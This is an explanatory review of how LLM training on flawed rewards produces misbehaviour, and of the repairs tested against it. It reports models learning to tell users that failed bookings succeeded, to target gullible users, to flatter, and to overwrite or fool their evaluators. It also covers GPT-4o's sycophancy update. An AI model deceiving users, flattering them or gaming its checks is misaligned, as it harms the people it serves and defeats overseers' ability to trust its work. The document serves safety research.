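Users of a product rate answers to their own questions, often without knowing whether the answer is right or what it will lead to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this feedback with language models that played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

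Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had gone through, which the users couldn't check. This is the hidden-error problem that Lang and colleagues analysed theoretically. The model also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful.

In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An audit would have found the feedback reliable for 98% of users, but the other 2% are still at risk if the policy can identify them. This was fairly easy in the simulation because the background notes on susceptible users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to identify. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so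 a developer relying on those tests could have missed the change.

A milder case arose in a real product a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

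It is unclear how much of the damage the ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. Users who approve of flattery in training will probably approve of it in a trial too. OpenAI gave the trial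 results priority over the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback.

A later, harmless case shows that a small bias in a reward can affect behaviour beyond the setting in which it was trained. From GPT-5.1 onward, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers, and its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant for good answers happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. This personality wrote only 2.5% of responses but produced 66.7% of the goblin mentions,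 about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit still spread to answers written without the personality.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and goblins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Removing a faulty reward doesn't undo what a model has learned from it, and the next model can learn the same behavior.

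### What decided the outcome

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has happened to try it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored answers against lists of criteria. Policies learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to find. In another experiment, models could overwrite the program that tested their answers, and only two of eight learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. When six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, two of them began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed instead of stalling.

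Short runs are hard to interpret because the number of steps before a policy finds an exploit varies so much. Some policies found one within 200 steps, while those trained on reasoning judges seem to have needed 700 or more. Zhang's main runs stopped at 400 steps. Finding no exploitation in a run of that length is only weak evidence that a longer run would be free of it.

The availability of legitimate reward also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to tamper with their evaluator sometimes tried, failed and stopped trying, then succeeded later, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Accuracy rose by 23 points with the full stories but stayed at chance with the shortened ones, where legitimate reward was almost unavailable. In Zhang's experiment, a correct program always had a good chance of passing the original tests, so producing a wrong one offered little advantage.

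Being able to earn reward honestly doesn't by itself prevent exploitation, though. The policies trained by Liu and colleagues could have earned higher scores by writing better answers, and for several hundred steps they may have done so, but they switched once they found an exploit that raised scores more reliably. An exploit that works on every request earns more reward than honest work that succeeds only some of the time, and this gap is widest for a weak policy on hard tasks. None of these studies varied reachability, training length and honest reward together, so how they trade off is still unknown.

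## Tests of repairs: correcting the reward and improving the judge

A designer whose judge makes errors can adjust the rewards to account for them or try to improve the judge. Adjusting the rewards is easier because it requires only estimates of the error rates a and b, but it works only if the errors are close to random.

### Correcting for known error rates

With random errors, the average observed reward is a + J × (true reward). Solving for the true reward gives the corrected reward:

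(observed reward - a) / J.

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2013 for classifiers trained on mislabelled data, and the preference loss rDPO uses the same idea. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so an approval becomes a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejection becomes -0.1 / 0.7 = -0.14. The judge approves 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Apart from rounding, good answers therefore average 0.8 × 1.29 - 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and bad answers average 0.1 × 1.29 - 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are the true rewards.

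Individual rewards vary more, however, because corrected approvals and rejections are always 1 / J apart. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, an approval becomes 6 and a rejection becomes -4. A good answer is equally likely to get either, so its average reward is still 1, but the variance is 25.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, extended the correction to reinforcement learning. They proved that the number of samples it needs grows at most in proportion to 1 / J². This bound is about twice as high for a judge with J = 0.7 as for a perfect judge, and a hundred times as high for a judge with J = 0.1.

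The correction helps most when the constant a matters, as it does in episodes of varying length. One test used CartPole, a game in which the learner earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200. The noise turned some of these rewards into -1. Under heavy noise, one standard algorithm scored 11.8 with the noisy rewards and 195.2 with corrected ones. A likely reason is that the average reward per step had become negative, so the learner gained by dropping the pole quickly. Under light noise, the same algorithm scored 187.8 without the correction and 181.4 with it.

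If the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them by treating the most common reward for each situation and action as the true one and counting how often the others occur. This requires the true reward to be the same every time and the majority to be right. With rates estimated this way, scores on five Atari games rose by an average of 85% at a 10% error rate and 81% at 30%, although the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262 at the 30% rate.

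### Why GRPO cancels the correction

If the judge approves two answers in a group of four, the corrected rewards are 1.29, 1.29, -0.14 and -0.14, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, -1 and -1. The uncorrected rewards give the same advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this happens with any correction that multiplies the rewards by a positive number and adds a constant. To have any effect, a correction must come after the normalisation or change it.

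Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the factor 1 / J remains. The correction therefore only enlarges the update, making it equal on average to the update from a perfect judge. The designer needs to know only J, not a and b separately.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect judge. To get this estimate, they subtract the variance added by the judge's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and half the answers good, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. Subtracting the 0.255 due to errors leaves 0.25, the variance of the true reward. The average gap in advantage between good and bad answers then rises from 1.4 to 2, the same as with a perfect judge.

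The estimate is unreliable in small groups. If a judge with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 approves four answers out of five, the estimated variance is -0.08, which is impossible. The method replaces such values with a small positive number.

### How much the correction gained

El Mansouri and colleagues first applied the correction to the planted random errors described earlier, using the true error rates. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy improved by 0.5 to 15.5 points in all 16 combinations of model, task and error rates.

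They then trained with real reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate. They set aside 20% of the questions, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes on both halves. For GSM8K, this was about 1,500 questions, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. If the altered answers were easier to reject than natural mistakes, the estimate of a is too low.

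| Policy | Reward model | Estimated J | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, programming | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
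| Llama-3.2-1B, programming | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gain is 6.7 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for so many improvements in a row, but the size of any one gain is uncertain. A second set of runs, with ordinary GRPO and Qwen3-0.6B, gives an idea of how uncertain:

| Source of reward | No correction | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and standard deviation |
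|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

In theory, the first two columns should be identical, because El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO cancels the correction. The drop from 76.5% to 72.8% is therefore more likely to be variation between runs, though they interpret it as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. Variation of that size could also produce most of the gains in the last column.

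It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from removing bias. With planted errors at J = 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction reached 71.0%, well above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. The model may instead have learned faster from larger updates. Training on uncorrected rewards with a higher learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

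### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on checkers that reject right answers, such as one that rejects 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. It proposes two corrections. The backward correction is the corrected reward above and needs both error rates. The forward correction reweights each answer in the update and needs only b.

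Weights of b for an approved answer and -(1 - b) for a rejected one have the required property. With b = 0.2, these are 0.2 and -0.8. Good answers average 0.8 × 0.2 - 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so on average training pushes them neither up nor down. If a = 0.1, bad answers average 0.1 × 0.2 - 0.9 × 0.8 = -0.7, which is -J, so training pushes them down. The false-positive rate affects the strength of the push but not the weights. The weights aren't divided by J, so the updates don't grow when J is small, but the useful part of the signal is still weak.

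To estimate b during training, the method sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the rule approves 60 answers out of 100, and the model overturns a quarter of the rejections it checks. Then about 10 of the 40 rejections are mistaken. If all the approvals are right, about 70 answers are correct, and b is about 10 / 70, or 14%. The estimate can track b as the policy changes, but the method can't detect false positives because it doesn't recheck approvals.

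Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues say the correction is effectively a change in learning rate.

### Where the corrections fail

In the hardest test of the forward correction, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions, half of which had one of the model's own mistakes as the answer key, and gave the method the true error rates. They also tested four other variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and methods that clip updates differently or skip unanimous groups. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

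The result was similar for the human errors in the database-query examples. Models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected examples, and gpt-oss-120b did much worse with the forward correction than with ordinary GRPO on the same faulty data.

The correction assumes that every right answer has the same chance of rejection. Here the chance was close to 0 on questions with a correct key and 1 on questions with a wrong key, so the average was b = 0.5. The forward weights are then +0.5 for approval and -0.5 for rejection on every question. On a question with a wrong key, the listed mistake always gets +0.5 and the right answer gets -0.5, so training still moves towards the mistake. Setting the correct weights for that question would require knowing that its key is wrong, and a designer who knew that could fix the key instead.

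In their experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate a single pair of error rates for all questions. Estimating a separate pair for each question wouldn't extend their theory to questions with wrong answer keys, because the theory requires a positive J on every question.

Correcting the reward with a single pair of rates doesn't solve the problem of convincing wrong answers either. With the starting rates from the earlier three-answer example (a = 0.11 and J = 0.69), the corrected reward averages 1.00 for A, the good answer, and 1.15 for C, the convincing bad one. C still gets the highest average reward because the correction rescales the rewards without changing their order.

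*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from rejections, which avoids the need to estimate error rates. This suits a checker whose rejections are reliable but whose approvals are not, such as an incomplete set of correct unit tests. Answer-matching rules are a poor fit because many of their rejections are wrong. A rejection also doesn't show which other answer should become more likely.

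### A second check on rejected answers

One natural repair for answer-matching rules is to have another judge review the answers they reject. *TinyV*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Xu and colleagues, does this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a similar combination of a rule and a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%.

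A second check can only turn rejections into approvals, so it lowers b and raises a. Suppose a rule has a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, and the second judge recognises 70% of the right answers that the rule rejected. This lowers b to 0.06. If the second judge also approves 10% of the wrong answers it sees, a rises to 0.11 and J improves from 0.79 to 0.83. If it approves 30% of them, a rises to 0.31 and J falls to 0.63. At about 14%, J stays the same. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV*'s false-positive rate is unreported, so its effect on J is unknown. The new false positives may also be easier to exploit than the old false negatives.

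Replacing the rule altogether with a trained verifier improved the policy less than the verifier's accuracy would suggest. xVerify, for example, was far more accurate than a standard rule on a fixed set of answers, but using it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Closing known loopholes

Other repairs aim at false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for words and symbols that made a model judge approve bad answers, then retrained the judge to reject those answers. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that the original had caused across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs didn't find those inputs, but a longer run or a stronger policy might.

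Changing the checker can sometimes remove a whole class of exploits. On a set of logic puzzles, policies learned to list the expected labels instead of working out the rule behind them, because the checker checked only the labels. A checker designed to reject such lists kept observed and true reward close together throughout training. Someone has to understand the exploit before they can make this kind of repair.

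Gaps in unit tests are easier to find. In the MBPP experiment, repairing the 18 sets of tests that looked worst in the audit would remove about half of the false positives. But those false positives had done little measurable harm to the trained model, so the benefit for training may be small. For larger software tasks, an automatic repair process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Hardening another group of graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest successes. Most studies of this kind measure how well the graders resist attack, not whether training on them produces a better policy.

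### Relabelling

The only repair known to work on wrong answer keys is to correct them. This produced the gains in Zhu and Kang's database experiment, but two researchers had to work on every example.

Checking a well-chosen part of the data may be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy's own majority answer served as the answer key, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another experiment, a majority answer counted only if a formal proof checker confirmed it. Policies trained this way averaged 35.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 for policies trained on correct answer keys.

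### Using a trusted checker on some steps

If an accurate judge is too expensive to use on every training step, it can supply the rewards on some steps and a cheaper judge on the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted false positives. Using the accurate judge on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau caused by the cheaper judge into a delay, but it only slightly slowed a collapse. Preventing the collapse took the accurate judge on every second step.

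In most cases, the policy still learned to trigger the cheap judge's errors, and the judge's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once every answer contains the trigger, the cheap judge approves the whole group, so GRPO makes no update. All further learning comes from the trusted steps, which explains why the policy keeps improving, but slowly.

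A designer may not know in advance whether a judge will cause a plateau or a collapse. Guarding against both would require using the trusted checker on half of all steps.

### Debate

Many tasks have no trusted checker. Debate is meant to make a model judge more accurate by giving it an opponent's criticism of the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe tests of this method at Google DeepMind, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and a second, Bob, attacks the solution. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice is right, and that decision is the training reward. After training, only Alice's first answer matters, so Bob's arguments need not be fair or even true.

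With Alice alone, the judge's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked early and then fell, but with Bob her accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from training on the judge alone and the peak from training on the correct answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach 69%. This comparison favors training on the judge alone, because stopping at its peak requires knowing the true accuracy.

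Bob learned to exploit the judge too, by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Debate can therefore replace false positives with false negatives, if Bob persuades the judge to reject good answers. In early experiments without a limit on the length of his visible output, accuracy collapsed. The instructions in the full paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), limit each visible reply to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this limit may also keep Bob from explaining subtle flaws. They used competition mathematics because the answers are known, so the results don't show how well debate works on the less clear-cut tasks they most want to use it for.

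### Which repairs suit which errors

| Repair | Errors it faced in training | What remains untested or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Correction from error rates | Random errors, format-dependent false negatives, real reward models | Failed on wrong keys; untested on exploitable false positives |
| Learning only from rejections | Unreliable approvals | Unsuitable where rejections are often wrong |
| Second check on rejections | Natural false negatives of rules | Exploitation of the second judge's own errors |
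| Retrained judge | Known inputs that fool the judge | Tested with one pairing of policy and judge |
| Better unit tests | Few training tests | Effect on the trained policy |
| Relabelling | Wrong keys | Errors in the checker itself |
| Trusted checker on some steps | Planted false positives | Natural errors of real judges |
| Debate | A model judge that the policy learns to fool | Tasks without known answers |

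Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no repair shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. A real judge can make all three kinds of error, so a designer may need several repairs, which can interfere with each other. For example, a second check that recovers right answers also gives the policy another judge to exploit, and an estimate of b based only on rejected answers would not detect that exploitation.
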